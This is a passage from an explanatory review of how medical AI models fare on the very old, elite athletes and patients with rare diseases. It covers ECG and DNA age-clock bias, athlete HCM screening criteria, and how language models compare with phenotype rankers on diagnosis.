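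The slope equals $R^2$ only in the population for which the model is the best predictor. Among 14,263 Brazilian public servants aged 35 to 74, the same model had an $R^2$ of 0.32, but the reported figures imply a slope of about 0.7, so using 0.32 as the slope would greatly exaggerate the pull toward the average. $R^2$ falls because a narrower age range leaves less variation to explain, even though the model's prediction for any given ECG is the same.

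Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence–Derived Heart Age with Chronological Age*, report errors by age for a Korean model developed on 292,484 ECGs from people without significant heart disease. On average, its predictions were 8.3 years too high for teenagers and 6.2 too high for people in their twenties, but 5.5 too low for people in their seventies and 10.3 too low for those in their eighties. With the study's $R^2$ of 0.783 and mean age of 51.4, the formula gives a shortfall of only about 7 years at age 83, so something else probably contributed in the oldest group. One possible cause is too little data, since only 1.4% of the people were 80 or older and the researchers excluded everyone over 90.

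Age estimates from photographs of faces show the same pattern. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) found it in every dataset tested. In the worst dataset, a collection of celebrity pictures, estimates averaged 5.8 years too high for people under 20 and 8.8 years too low for people aged 60 and over.

An estimate with this fault can still be useful. In Lima and colleagues' test group, patients whose ECG-age exceeded their real age by more than 8 years died at 1.79 times the rate of those with a smaller gap, after adjustment for age and sex. The adjustment matters because the raw gap depends partly on age. By the formula, a typical 95-year-old has a gap of −13 years and would be grouped with people whose hearts appear young for their age. Hempel, Ribeiro and colleagues applied the Brazilian model to a German cohort in *Explainable AI associates ECG aging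 effects with increased cardiovascular risk* (2025), and limited their risk analysis to ages 40 to 75 because of the model's weaknesses outside that range.

### Clocks for centenarians

DNA-based ageing clocks have been less accurate for the very old. In *Centenarian clocks*, Dec, Clement and colleagues (2023) applied three widely used clocks to samples from people aged 40 to 115. The estimated ages correlated strongly with true age (0.88 to 0.92), but for people over 100 they were too low by medians of 18, 12 and 15 years, one for each clock.

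Dec and colleagues attribute the underestimates to regression toward the mean, which probably explains only part of them. With correlations that high, the best predictor fitted to their sample would underestimate age by roughly 6 to 8 years at the centenarians' average age of 105.6. The clocks were developed on other datasets, so this estimate may not apply to them exactly. DNA marks may also change differently late in life. The marks' associations with age between 40 and 90 correlated only weakly (0.23) with those after 90, although Dec and colleagues suspect that this reflects the mixture of groups in their data.

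They then built three new clocks. Two were trained on 7,039 samples from people over 40, including 184 centenarians, and had median errors among centenarians of 4.3 and 2.3 years. The third was trained on the centenarians alone and had a median error of 1.8 years. Centenarians differ little in age, which makes that result less impressive. If their ages followed a bell curve, guessing the same age for all of them would produce a median error of about 2.4 years. The new clocks still underestimated centenarians' ages, and Dec and colleagues expect them to underestimate the age of anyone over 115.

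At 117, Maria Branyas was estimated to be 15 or 23 years younger than she was, depending on the account. Standard clocks underestimate the ages of centenarians in general by nearly that much, so most of the gap could have arisen even if she wasn't ageing unusually slowly. She could only be fairly compared with other people aged 117, and there are almost none.

### A correction that needs the answer

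Researchers usually correct for the pull with a straight line. Wilsgaard, Rosamond and colleagues (2025), in *A New Biomarker of Aging Derived From Electrocardiograms Improves Risk Prediction*, write the procedure out. They fit the gap between predicted and true age as a linear function of true age, and then subtract the fitted gap from each prediction:

$$\text{corrected} = \text{predicted} - (b_0 + b_1 \times \text{true age})$$

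In the ECG example, $b_1$ is −0.30 and $b_0$ is 15.3, so the fitted gap at 95 is −13.2 years. A 95-year-old whose raw prediction is 85 has a corrected age of about 98, so the ECG looks about three years older than is usual at 95.

That answer makes sense if a doctor knows the patient's birth date and wants to know whether the heart has aged unusually fast. The formula can't help if the age is in doubt. Dec and colleagues built their clocks for such cases, because the United States didn't have acceptable birth registration in every state until 1933, and some people who claim a record age have no reliable document.

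Putting the true age into the correction formula also makes a model look more accurate than it is. Beheshti, Nugent and colleagues (2019), in *Bias-adjustment in neuroimaging-based brain age frameworks*, estimated age from scans of the brain's glucose use. Among 75 healthy people held out for testing, the average error was 4.7 years without correction and 2.7 years with a correction that used true age. A correction that only stretched the predictions, without using true age, gave 9.0 years. According to *Toward MR protocol-agnostic, unbiased brain age predicted from clinical-grade MRIs*, the correlation between corrected and true age can't fall below about 0.87 even if the scans contain no information about age.

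Later researchers have continued the practice. *Mapping the brain-web morphology to characterise ageing and cognitive impairment* compared several corrections and adopted Beheshti's because it had the lowest error. But Beheshti's formula includes the person's actual age, which is the value being predicted, so it has an obvious advantage when corrections are compared by error. De Lange and colleagues' advice to inspect the uncorrected results is sound.

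### Missing people and surviving people

Some prediction errors for very old people arise because the data include too few of them, not because of regression toward the mean. *Cardiovascular Risk Prediction in Older Adults* (Colantonio and Bittner, 2025) finds that researchers developed most of the heart-risk scores in current guidelines without very old people, and that these scores typically perform worse in older adults. The American pooled cohort equations, for instance, cover ages 40 to 79, and *Managing Hypercholesterolemia in Adults Older Than 75 years* notes that the underlying data include few people over 70. Studies designed for older people often leave out the frailest. The ASPREE score, for people aged 70 and over, comes from a study that excluded anyone with dementia or a physical disability.

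Survivorship is a different problem, and more complete records wouldn't fix it. Suppose that 1,000 people with high blood pressure and 1,000 without it are all 60 years old, and that half of each group is frail. By age 90, 250 robust and 25 frail people remain in the first group, compared with 300 robust and 150 frail people in the second. Over the next year, 10% of robust people and 40% of frail people die, and high blood pressure adds 2 percentage points to either figure. In total, about 15% of those with high blood pressure die, compared with 20% of those without it. High blood pressure still harms everyone who has it, but it now looks protective because it has left fewer frail people alive. A model that learned this pattern could predict deaths at 90 quite well, but a doctor would be wrong to leave high blood pressure untreated on that basis.

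In real data, the link between a risk factor and harm weakens with age more often than it reverses. Colantonio and Bittner report that diabetes, high blood pressure, obesity and high cholesterol multiply heart risk by less in older people than in younger ones, although older people with these conditions have a higher absolute risk. In *Development and validation of a nomogram for early nutritional risk stratification*, a study of older patients with sepsis from lung infections, each extra year of age raised the odds of nutritional risk by 13% among patients under 80 but made no detectable difference from 80 onwards. Reversals can also have causes other than survivorship. Among centenarians in Hong Kong, low creatinine went with a higher risk of death, though doctors usually worry about high creatinine, a sign of failing kidneys. Muscle produces creatinine, so low levels may reflect heavy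 muscle loss.

Lima and colleagues noticed that patients whose ECG-age was far above their real age were younger on average than other patients. They suggested that older people with such hearts had already died. That may be partly true, but regression toward the mean would produce the same pattern even if nobody had died. Age predictions from the brain scans of 7- to 20-year-olds are also pulled toward the average, and very few people die at those ages.

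### Predicting death after 85

The best evidence on the very old as a separate group comes from *Machine learning prediction of survival in centenarians after age 100* (Mak, Yue and colleagues, 2025), which used public hospital records from Hong Kong. In a cohort of 174,606 people aged 85 to 105, the study compared a model based on diagnosed diseases with one based on albumin (a blood protein), urea and recent hospital stays. Both models also included age and sex. The study measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

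| Age | People | Died within a year | Diagnoses, one-year AUROC | Blood tests and hospital stays, one-year AUROC | Blood tests and hospital stays, five-year AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85–89 | 106,270 | 7.9% | 0.693 | 0.745 | 0.701 |
| 90–94 | 50,154 | 13.3% | 0.649 | 0.717 | 0.688 |
| 95–99 | 15,326 | 20.4% | 0.605 | 0.682 | 0.686 |
| 100–105 | 2,856 | 27.8% | 0.601 | 0.673 | 0.693 |

One-year predictions got steadily worse with age, while five-year ranking hardly changed. Mak and colleagues analysed each age band separately, so the decline doesn't seem to come from younger people dominating the fit. Diagnoses lost most of their predictive value. In a separate analysis of 9,718 centenarians, heart disease, cancer and neurological disease were not among the top predictors, possibly because people who reach 100 have mostly avoided them.

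Other studies mostly point the same way, with smaller numbers or younger cut-offs. *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool* tested a model that predicts how well nursing-home residents will manage daily activities. Its one-year predictions from repeat assessments had an AUROC of 0.808 for residents under 60 and 0.717 for those aged 80 and over. *Derivation and Validation of Prediction Models for Prolonged Length of Stay* had mixed results for older hospital patients with diabetes. Its length-of-stay model did better for people over 84 than for those under 75 in one outside test (0.785 against 0.741) and worse in another (0.645 against 0.726), but the uncertainty ranges for the oldest group were too wide to conclude much from either result.

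A model can also rank people reasonably well and still get the level of risk wrong. Older people often die of something else before they have a heart attack or stroke, and a score that ignores this will tend to overestimate their risk. The European SCORE2-OP accounts for these other deaths, but it still predicted too many cardiovascular events in a French cohort with an average age of 76. It predicted events in 14.0% of people over ten years, and the observed figure was 10.6%, according to *SCORE2‐Older Persons (SCORE2‐OP)*.

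### More people or better measurements

More records of very old people would let a model learn what happens at 95 instead of extending a pattern from 75, and learn which risk factors weaken with age. The retrained DNA clocks suggest that the gain can be large. But if the ECGs of some 95-year-olds are indistinguishable from those of many 80-year-olds, more ECGs won't separate them. Training only on the very old also leaves a pull toward the average, but the average is older. A clock trained only on centenarians pulls its estimates toward about 106, so it will tend to make a 115-year-old look too young and a 100-year-old too old.

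Only more informative measurements can weaken the pull itself. If a better test raised $R^2$ from 0.70 to 0.95, the average prediction for a 95-year-old would rise from 82 to 93. Missing information may also limit predictions of death. For the centenarians in Mak and colleagues' study, the best machine-learning method predicted one-year mortality with an AUROC of 0.707, and logistic regression, a much simpler method, reached 0.704. The records had no measures of cognition, mobility or grip strength, although smaller studies have found that mental and physical function predict survival past 100.

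Even with such measurements, a model can predict poorly. The American SENIOR score, for people of 75 and over, includes mobility and a short cognitive test. Colantonio and Bittner report that in an outside population it scored only 0.59, on a scale much like AUROC, and substantially overpredicted risk. Repeating a cheap test may help a little. Hempel and colleagues found that people whose ECG-age was more than 8 years above their actual age at one examination died at 1.43 times the rate of people whose estimate was about right. For people with the same result at two examinations five or six years apart, the ratio was 1.65, although the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily.

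## Judged by the wrong standard of normal: elite athletes

An accurate measurement can still mislead a doctor or a model that compares it with the wrong people, and a better instrument wouldn't prevent the mistake. A resting pulse of 38 usually reflects years of training in a rower, but in a sedentary man of 80 it may mean that the heart's natural pacemaker is failing.

### How training changes the heart

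During hard exercise the heart pumps far more blood than at rest. *Should young athletes be screened for cardiomyopathies* (McColgan, Villarroel and Gehmlich, 2023) describes how its muscle cells adapt by building new contractile units side by side. This thickens each cell, and eventually the wall of the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber. According to Singstad, weightlifters mainly develop thicker walls, while runners develop a larger chamber with walls in proportion. Rowers and cyclists have the largest increase in chamber size, and their walls are also relatively thick. A larger chamber pumps more blood per beat, and training also strengthens the nerve signals that slow the heart, so an athlete's resting pulse can be low. On an ECG, thicker muscle tends to produce taller spikes.

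Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM), an inherited disease that affects about 1 in 500 people, also thickens the heart wall, but without any extra load to explain it. The muscle fibres are disordered and scar tissue forms among them, which can set off a fatal heart rhythm during exercise. Many people with HCM have no symptoms.

Wall thickness alone often can't separate the two conditions. McColgan and colleagues describe a study of 4,450 elite Italian athletes whom the national screening programme had already cleared. Heart ultrasounds (echocardiograms) showed thickened walls in 41 of them. In 30 of these, the walls measured 13 to 15 mm and the chamber was clearly enlarged, which suggested training was the cause, since HCM tends to leave the chamber small. Four others had 13 mm walls and no enlargement. It took doctors 8 to 12 years of repeated scans to determine that one had HCM, one possibly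 had it, and two had harmless conditions. An ECG shows chamber size only indirectly, so a model that reads only ECGs lacks the measurement that settled most of these cases.

### Criteria written for athletes

Doctors who read athletes' ECGs too strictly raise many false alarms. In another Italian study that McColgan and colleagues review, 40% of 1,005 athletes had ECGs that looked abnormal, but only 7% of the athletes in that group had a heart abnormality. Nearly half of the 53 athletes with a heart abnormality had ECGs that looked normal.

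Cardiologists have since made several revisions to the list of findings that call for further tests. The 2010 European criteria classed signs of an enlarged left atrium (an upper chamber) and a leftward tilt in the heart's electrical axis as abnormal, even if either was the only unusual finding. The 2017 International Criteria treat either finding as harmless when it occurs alone.

Researchers compared the two sets of criteria on 200 patients with HCM and 563 athletes. *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiography for the Detection of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy in Athletes* (De Medeiros Quirino, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) reports that specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative) rose from 86.9% with the older criteria to 95.9% with the newer ones. Sensitivity (the share of people with the disease who test positive) fell from 95.5% to 93%. The newer criteria correctly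 cleared 51 more athletes but missed 5 more patients, and the difference in missed patients is small enough to be due to chance.

Suppose doctors screen 100,000 athletes, and 1 in 500 has HCM, as in the general population. Then 200 have HCM and 99,800 do not. The last row of the table assumes that an AI model is as accurate in athletes as it was in hospital patients, with a sensitivity of 82.8% and a specificity of 87.7%.

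| Test | Sick athletes flagged | Sick athletes missed | Healthy athletes flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 European criteria | 191 | 9 | 13,074 | 1 in 69 |
| 2017 International Criteria | 186 | 14 | 4,092 | 1 in 23 |
| AI model at its hospital accuracy | 166 | 34 | 12,275 | 1 in 75 |

The 2017 criteria spare almost 9,000 healthy athletes a false alarm, at a cost of five more missed cases. The AI model would do worse than the 2017 criteria on both counts, although cardiologists would consider its hospital results good. (The comparison is rough, since the tests involved different patients and the model's cut-off could be moved.)

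These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If HCM keeps many people out of competitive sport and only 1 athlete in 2,000 has it, the number of false alarms hardly changes, but only about 1 alarm in 89 is real under the 2017 criteria. The false-alarm rate may be lower in practice. *Performance of the 'International Criteria' for interpretation of athletes' ECGs* found that the 2017 criteria marked only 1.9% of 1,862 Dutch ECGs as abnormal, less than half the rate in the table. Sensitivity may be lower too. In a different comparison of patients and athletes, the same criteria detected only 64.2% of HCM cases, which would mean about 72 missed cases per 100,000 athletes instead of 14.

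### Models that learned from patients

An ECG foundation model is a network that learns general features from a very large collection of recordings. Developers then adapt it to particular tasks. In *ECG foundation models for cardiovascular screening*, Goelz, Lang and colleagues (2026) adapted three of these models on 87,662 clinical ECGs from people with an average age of 59, then tested them on 43 male professional footballers with an average age of 20. Sensitivity, averaged over the diagnostic labels, fell from 0.81–0.89 on clinical recordings to 0.36–0.57 on the footballers' recordings.

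Two labels for a slow pulse help explain the drop. "Sinus bradycardia" means a slow rhythm that starts in the normal place, and the models recognised it in 89 to 94% of the footballers who had it. But they missed all 17 footballers that a cardiologist had given the broader label "bradycardia". That label appears on only 0.32% of the clinical recordings, but on 40% of the footballers'. Goelz and colleagues argue that hospital doctors use it when a slow pulse is a problem, and that the models learned to use it the same way.

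That may well be right, but part of the drop may be a disagreement over vocabulary. A single cardiologist labelled the footballers' ECGs, and the labels then had to fit categories designed for hospital data. The average also gives a label that applied to one footballer as much weight as one that applied to all 43.

The models made relatively few false diagnoses among the footballers, with average specificity of 0.93 or above. The label "normal sinus rhythm" was a more practical problem. All 43 footballers had this rhythm, but the models assigned the label to only 40 to 51% of them, because in the clinical data it is used only for people with no other rhythm label. A clinic that used the label to clear athletes would hold back about half of them or more. The models also missed all 18 cases of bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical signals. That label can cover both the right-sided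 form, which is often harmless in athletes, and the left-sided form, which usually needs investigation.

Models that estimate age from an ECG can make healthy athletes look ill. Goelz and colleagues cite a preprint, *Does explainable AI-ECG heart age differentiate pathological from physiological LV remodeling*, in which a model assigned 38.9% of healthy professional athletes an accelerated ECG-age, which usually means one more than 8 years above the true age. Changes to the heart from training are probably only part of the cause, because regression toward the mean also makes these models overestimate young people's ages.

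### How few studies tested athletes

De Medeiros Quirino and colleagues searched for all studies that used heart imaging to check how well AI detects hypertrophic cardiomyopathy from athletes' ECGs. They screened 721 records and found one that qualified, a conference abstract. Of the 56 reports they rejected after a full reading, 43 had no separate results for athletes.

The abstract describes 845 college and professional athletes at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona. Only 99 of them had an echocardiogram, and one of those had HCM. The correlation between the model's score and the disease was 0.173, which was not statistically significant. If this is an ordinary correlation, then with one case among 99 people, the sick athlete's score must have been $0.173 \times \sqrt{98} \approx 1.7$ standard deviations above the group's average. This hints that the model gives higher scores to athletes with HCM,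 but the evidence comes from one person, and nobody knows how many of the 746 athletes without an echocardiogram had the disease.

A larger test appeared after the review's search had closed. Researchers trained a model on ECGs from a Boston hospital and applied it to 1,115 competitive athletes in Italy, 30 of whom had a heart muscle disease or a weakly pumping heart. Its AUROC fell from 0.89 in the hospital to 0.69 in the athletes. At a cut-off chosen after the results were known, it flagged 73% of the sick athletes and cleared 73% of the rest, but only about 6% of those it flagged were sick. About 98% of the athletes it cleared were healthy, compared with 97.3% of all the athletes.

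The wrong standard of normal probably explains only part of this result. Some of the diseases may not yet have affected the athletes' ECGs, and a better standard would not help detect those.

General-purpose chatbots have also done badly. Palermi, Vecchiato and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT’s Limitations in Athlete ECG Interpretation*, gave ChatGPT version 5 ECG images from 2,950 competitive athletes and asked for a disease score from 0 to 100. The AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. When any score of 1 or more counted as an alarm, the chatbot missed 79% of the 450 athletes with confirmed cardiovascular disease, including 56 whose ECGs were plainly abnormal. The paper calls this cut-off optimal, which can't be right, because it flagged 33% of healthy athletes and only 21% of sick ones. The chatbot received no medical history and could reply only with a number, so the test doesn't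 show what a newer model could do with more information.

Some older papers report near-perfect accuracy. Bellfield, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues (2022), in *The Athlete's Heart and Machine Learning*, cite a network that sorted athletes' ECGs into normal and three kinds of heart problem with 90% accuracy, and a later version that reached 100%. De Medeiros Quirino and colleagues examined a paper from the same group and found that it used only 40 people and that each person's ECG data appeared in both the training and test sets. A network can do well on such a test by recognising individuals.

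### Learning what a trained heart looks like

A more direct remedy is to train models on data from athletes, and one small experiment had promising results. It included 130 athletes with abnormal T-wave inversion, in which a wave that normally points up on the ECG points down. Half had confirmed heart disease and half had benign changes from training. The best model classified 86.2% of them correctly, while an experienced cardiologist classified 50% correctly, no better than chance. The researchers tried many versions of the model and reported the best, so its accuracy on new athletes is probably lower. But even a much smaller advantage would be useful because doctors find these athletes so hard to diagnose.

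Other work shows that fitness can be detected on the ECG. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification of “Athlete's Heart” using machine learning of conventional 12-lead ECG*, studied 2,296 Taiwanese military men who had run 3,000 metres. Their best model identified the fastest 10% with an AUROC of 0.81, using ECG measurements together with traits such as age and weight. They call these men elite, but the group averaged about 12 and a half minutes, far slower than elite runners. The fastest men were also younger and lighter than the rest, and body weight was one of the model's strongest predictors. Fan and colleagues did not compare the runners with heart patients, so their result doesn't show that a model can tell a trained heart from a diseased one, which is much harder.

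Singstad's Norwegian database contains recordings from 28 elite athletes, 19 men and 9 women. Of these, 24 are rowers, two are kayakers and two are cyclists, and Singstad warns that the recordings may represent rowers better than athletes in general. None of the athletes had a heart scan as part of the study. A cardiologist found no sign of disease in any of the recordings, so they can be used to test a model for false alarms but not for missed cases.

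Even a good collection of athletes' ECGs would not settle which athletes to compare a person with. Goelz's footballers and Fan's runners were all men. Up to 18% of African American adult athletes have heart walls thicker than 12 mm, so a limit that suits white athletes would wrongly flag many of them. A weightlifter's heart differs from a marathon runner's, and an athlete's own earlier scans may be a better guide than a comparison with either group.

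Telling a model only that someone is an athlete is also risky. Athletes can have hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM) too, and a model that discounts a thick heart wall in a healthy rower because of this information will also discount it in a rower with HCM. It would help more to give the model a measurement that differs between the two, such as the size of the heart chamber.

Consumer devices could eventually collect far more data on athletes' hearts. McColgan and colleagues cite the Apple Heart Study, in which a watch-based algorithm flagged an irregular pulse in 0.52% of 419,297 people, and 84% of its alerts were correct. But that study was about detecting atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder, in the general public. A registered trial, NCT06290570, is designed to test whether AI can tell hypertrophic cardiomyopathy from athlete's heart using both standard and consumer ECG devices.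 It had no results when De Medeiros Quirino and colleagues searched in June 2026.

### Barring the healthy and clearing the sick

A false alarm usually leads to more tests rather than a ban. In the Italian registry behind *Prevalence and significance of ECG abnormalities in athletes* (2026), doctors investigated 129 athletes with selected abnormalities and disqualified 25. McColgan and colleagues quote an American price of $431 per echocardiogram. At that price, the extra false alarms under the 2010 criteria would cost about $3.9 million per 100,000 athletes. An athlete in the grey zone may also wait years for an answer, and McColgan and colleagues note that permanent exclusion from sport can lead to depression.

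Missed cases are much rarer but can be fatal. Bellfield and colleagues put sudden cardiac death at 1.25 to 2.5 per 100,000 young athletes a year. If HCM caused all of these deaths and every athlete with HCM ran the same risk, the five extra cases that the 2017 criteria miss would account for one death every 16 to 32 years. The true rate would be higher if screening has already reduced deaths, which is disputed. Goelz and colleagues report that sudden deaths among athletes fell by 90% after Italy made screening compulsory, but that Israel saw no significant fall. Even if the true rate were several times higher, avoiding 9,000 false alarms in every 100,000 athletes would still seem to justify missing the five extra cases.

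AI should be compared with real doctors, who also miss cases. McColgan and colleagues cite a test in which 53 paediatric cardiologists recognised HCM on an ECG only 60% of the time. A model that reliably did better could save lives, particularly where no sports cardiologist is available, but nobody has yet shown such a result in a representative group of athletes. Until someone does, an AI reading of "normal" is a poor reason to cancel a scan that a doctor would otherwise have ordered.

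The balance between the two errors also depends on what happens after a diagnosis. The athletes diagnosed with HCM in the study of 4,450 Italians had to stop competing. American guidance has moved toward letting doctor and athlete decide together. The American College of Cardiology's *Care of the Athletic Heart 2025* (2025) links this change to new data on the safety of competing with heart disease. McColgan and colleagues mention nearly 400 athletes with implanted defibrillators, which can shock the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. None of them died during sport in more than three years of follow-up. If a diagnosis no longer ends a career automatically, a false alarm does less damage, and doctors can reasonably accept more false alarms for each additional case they catch.

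## Too few examples to learn from: people with rare diseases

Many rare diseases don't have thousands of patients to record. Healthy athletes are also scarce in hospital data, but mainly because they seldom need a hospital, and a determined researcher could record thousands of them. A disease is usually defined as rare if it affects fewer than 1 in 2,000 people. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, a review of published tests, counts more than 7,000 such diseases, which together affect over 300 million people. Diagnosis takes four to eight years on average.

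A large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, can get around part of the shortage because it can learn about a disease from textbooks and case reports, without any patient's records. How well it learns depends on how much people have written about the disease.

### Rare in the population, rare in print

Thousands of documents link cystic fibrosis to salty sweat in many different wordings, so training adjusts a language model thousands of times in roughly the same direction. If a disease appears in only a dozen papers, the model gets only a dozen adjustments, and training on other text can partly undo them. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites research that defines rarity by how often something appears in the training text, including *Large language models struggle to learn long-tail knowledge* (Kandpal and colleagues, 2023).

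Adding text to the training data helps, even if the text is invented. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, trained one model on published cases and another on the same cases plus fictional ones, which language models wrote from lists of each disease's known findings. For diseases with no real case in the training data, the fictional cases raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. Accuracy was roughly proportional to the number of fictional cases per disease raised to the power 0.082, so 30 cases per disease gave about a third more right answers than one.

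People write more about common diseases, so prevalence and fame usually go together. One exception is progeria, in which children seem to age rapidly. It is among the rarest diseases known, yet it appears in films and news stories. Researchers disagree about whether prevalence or fame affects AI models' accuracy. According to Jiang and colleagues, the study that introduced RareArena, a large set of test cases, found that models were no less accurate on rarer diseases. They say it attributed differences in accuracy to how often medical papers mention a disease. Jiang and colleagues object that RareArena's cases all come from published reports, so somebody had written about even the rarest disease in the set.

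Jiang and colleagues also tried to hold fame constant, using the number of patients with each disease in their own collection as a proxy. Accuracy was still about 15 percentage points higher on less-rare diseases than on the rarest ones, compared with 16 before the adjustment. That seems to favour prevalence as the cause, but the proxy is weak because one curator created 98.7% of the records, so the patient counts partly reflect what that person chose to enter. A second check, which paired diseases with similar numbers of patients, had only 13 pairs. They don't claim to have separated the effects of fame and prevalence.

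### Tools that match findings to profiles

An older kind of software, the phenotype ranker, relies on disease profiles instead of learning from text. (A phenotype is an observable feature of a patient, such as seizures or short stature.) Curators write a profile of each disease from the medical literature, using a standard vocabulary of about 18,000 findings called the Human Phenotype Ontology. A doctor describes the patient in the same vocabulary, and the software ranks diseases by how well their profiles match the description.

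Rare findings count for more. In the ranker that Jiang and colleagues built for their study, each finding $t$ has an information content:

$$\mathrm{IC}(t) = -\log\left(\frac{\text{number of diseases with finding } t}{\text{number of all diseases}}\right)$$

Their catalogue has 8,553 diseases. With natural logarithms, a finding that occurs in 1,000 of them scores about 2.1, while one that occurs in only 10 scores about 6.8. Other tools use different calculations. *Rare-Disease Diagnosis on the ZebraMap Multimodal Case Report Dataset* (Islam, Jamal and Alkhathlan, 2026) describes LIRICAL, which uses likelihood ratios to estimate the probability of each disease. Exomiser, which clinics use, can combine the findings with the patient's genetic variants.

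A ranker needs only one good profile per disease, so it can rank a disease with five published patients nearly as well as one with 50,000. But it depends on curators to keep the profiles current and on someone to translate the patient's story into the standard terms.

### The same patients, ranked by both kinds of tool

Jiang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 2,000 patients sampled from a public collection of 10,374 records with confirmed diagnoses. They called a disease ultra-rare if it affects fewer than 10 people per million and less-rare if it affects more, and analysed diseases of unknown prevalence separately. Every tool received a list of the patient's findings, without genetic results or a written history. The table shows Recall@1, the share of patients for whom a tool ranked the correct diagnosis first.

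| Tool | Less-rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (small language model) | 40.1% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (best small model on ultra-rare diseases) | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (best medical model on ultra-rare diseases) | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no reasoning | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Exomiser, findings only (ranks genes) | 21.2% | 13.3% |
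| Jiang and colleagues' ranker | 31.4% | 25.6% |

The study included eight models small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. Seven of them scored between 33% and 41% on less-rare diseases (the eighth scored 7%), and none scored above 4.6% on ultra-rare ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is far larger, lost a little over half its accuracy between the two groups. Step-by-step reasoning added 1.9 points to its accuracy among the ultra-rare patients it answered both with and without reasoning. The gain appears to be almost 4 points in the overall ultra-rare results, but with reasoning on, the model gave no usable answer for 90 of the 939 patients, and those were harder cases.

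A few well-known diseases make the drop in accuracy look steeper. Neurofibromatosis type 1, a genetic disorder that causes tumours along the nerves, accounts for 405 of the 1,167 less-rare patients in the full collection, and the five most frequent diseases account for 60%. When every disease counts equally, the small models' accuracy on less-rare diseases is about 10%, compared with about 40% when every patient counts equally. Their accuracy on ultra-rare diseases stays between 1% and 5%. The drop from less-rare to ultra-rare diseases is then roughly twofold to sixfold, rather than about ninefold to 25-fold. Averaging over patients gives a better estimate of how many people in this collection a tool would help, while averaging over diseases better reflects the breadth of its medical knowledge.

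### Why the ranker's 25.6% is uncertain

The ranker had an unfair advantage because curators wrote many of the disease profiles from the same papers that described the test patients. For 61% of patients with ultra-rare diseases, the paper reporting their case was also a source for their disease's profile, so the ranker was partly matching patients to their own case reports. Without any correction for this overlap, it scored 49.4%.

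Jiang and colleagues got 25.6% after removing from the profile every finding whose only source was the patient's own paper. This may be too lenient, because the same curator often took the remaining findings from related papers. When they removed every finding that the patient's paper mentioned, even if other papers confirmed it, the score fell to 5.2%. That is probably too harsh, because it removes real features of the disease.

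Tests on outside patients support a figure nearer the top of the range. The ranker scored 23.0% on 243 patients with ultra-rare diseases, drawn from three collections that unrelated groups had assembled. But its score ranged from 0% on 27 patients in a German collection to 54% on 39 patients in a Canadian one.

The ranker is therefore probably better than the small language models, but it is unclear whether it is better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Among patients with ultra-rare diseases whose own paper supported none of the matched findings, the ranker scored 9.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 19.3%. Those patients' diseases also had thinner profiles, which would lower the ranker's score in any case. Nobody corrected the language models' results for the possibility that the models had read the same case reports in training.

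Incomplete descriptions lowered a language model's score more than a ranker's, even though the language model can draw on general knowledge. When Jiang and colleagues deleted the most informative 30% of each patient's findings, the ranker's score on ultra-rare diseases fell from 25.6% to 16.6%, and that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro without reasoning fell from 18.6% to 5.6%.

### A ceiling that better confidence cannot raise

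A tool with low accuracy could still be useful if it answered only when it was likely to be right. Simple counting limits how far this can go. Suppose a tool would be right about a fraction $p$ of $N$ patients, and it answers for a fraction $c$ of them, its answer rate. It answers $cN$ patients, and no more than $pN$ of those answers can be right, so

$$\text{accuracy among answered patients} \;\le\; \min\left(1, \frac{pN}{cN}\right) = \min\left(1, \frac{p}{c}\right).$$

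Llama-3.1-8B was right about 43 of the 939 ultra-rare patients (4.6%). If it answered for only 10% of them, or 94 people, at most 46% of its answers could be right, even if those 94 included all 43 patients it got right. To be right half the time at that answer rate, a tool needs an overall accuracy of at least 5%, and none of the eight small models reaches that. Recalibrating the confidence scores would change which answers the tool gives, but not how many patients the model gets right overall.

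Real confidence scores fall short of the ceiling. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's scores separated its right answers from its wrong ones very well (AUROC 0.905), but it was right for only 4.3% of patients with ultra-rare diseases. When it answered only for the 16% of patients with the highest confidence scores, 16% of its answers were right, compared with a ceiling of 27%. Lowering the answer rate raises the ceiling but doesn't necessarily raise accuracy. At an answer rate of 2 to 3%, Llama-3.1-8B could in principle be right every time, but it was right about 11% of the time.

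The ceiling also depends on what counts as a correct answer. If the right disease only has to be among five suggestions, Llama-3.1-8B's overall accuracy rises to 8.4% and its ceiling to 84%, and only four of the eight small models remain below the 50% target. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passes even the stricter test. With reasoning, it correctly diagnosed up to 79% of the patients with ultra-rare diseases in its most confident tenth, although that figure assumes ties in its stated confidence break in its favour.

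### The gap between the top two scores

A ranker gives every disease a score. Jiang and colleagues found that the gap between the top two scores is a much better guide to when to trust the ranker than the top score alone. Suppose patient A has 40 recorded findings, and the two best-matching diseases score 120 and 118. Patient B has 10 findings, and the two best score 45 and 25. Patient A's top score is higher only because having more findings gives every disease more chances to match. By the gap measure, patient B's result is more trustworthy, because the top disease leads by 20 points rather than 2.

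In symbols, the score of disease $d$ for patient $x$ has a part $b(x)$ that all diseases share and a part $r(d \mid x)$ that is specific to the disease. Subtraction removes the shared part:

$$s_1 - s_2 = \big(b(x) + r_1\big) - \big(b(x) + r_2\big) = r_1 - r_2$$

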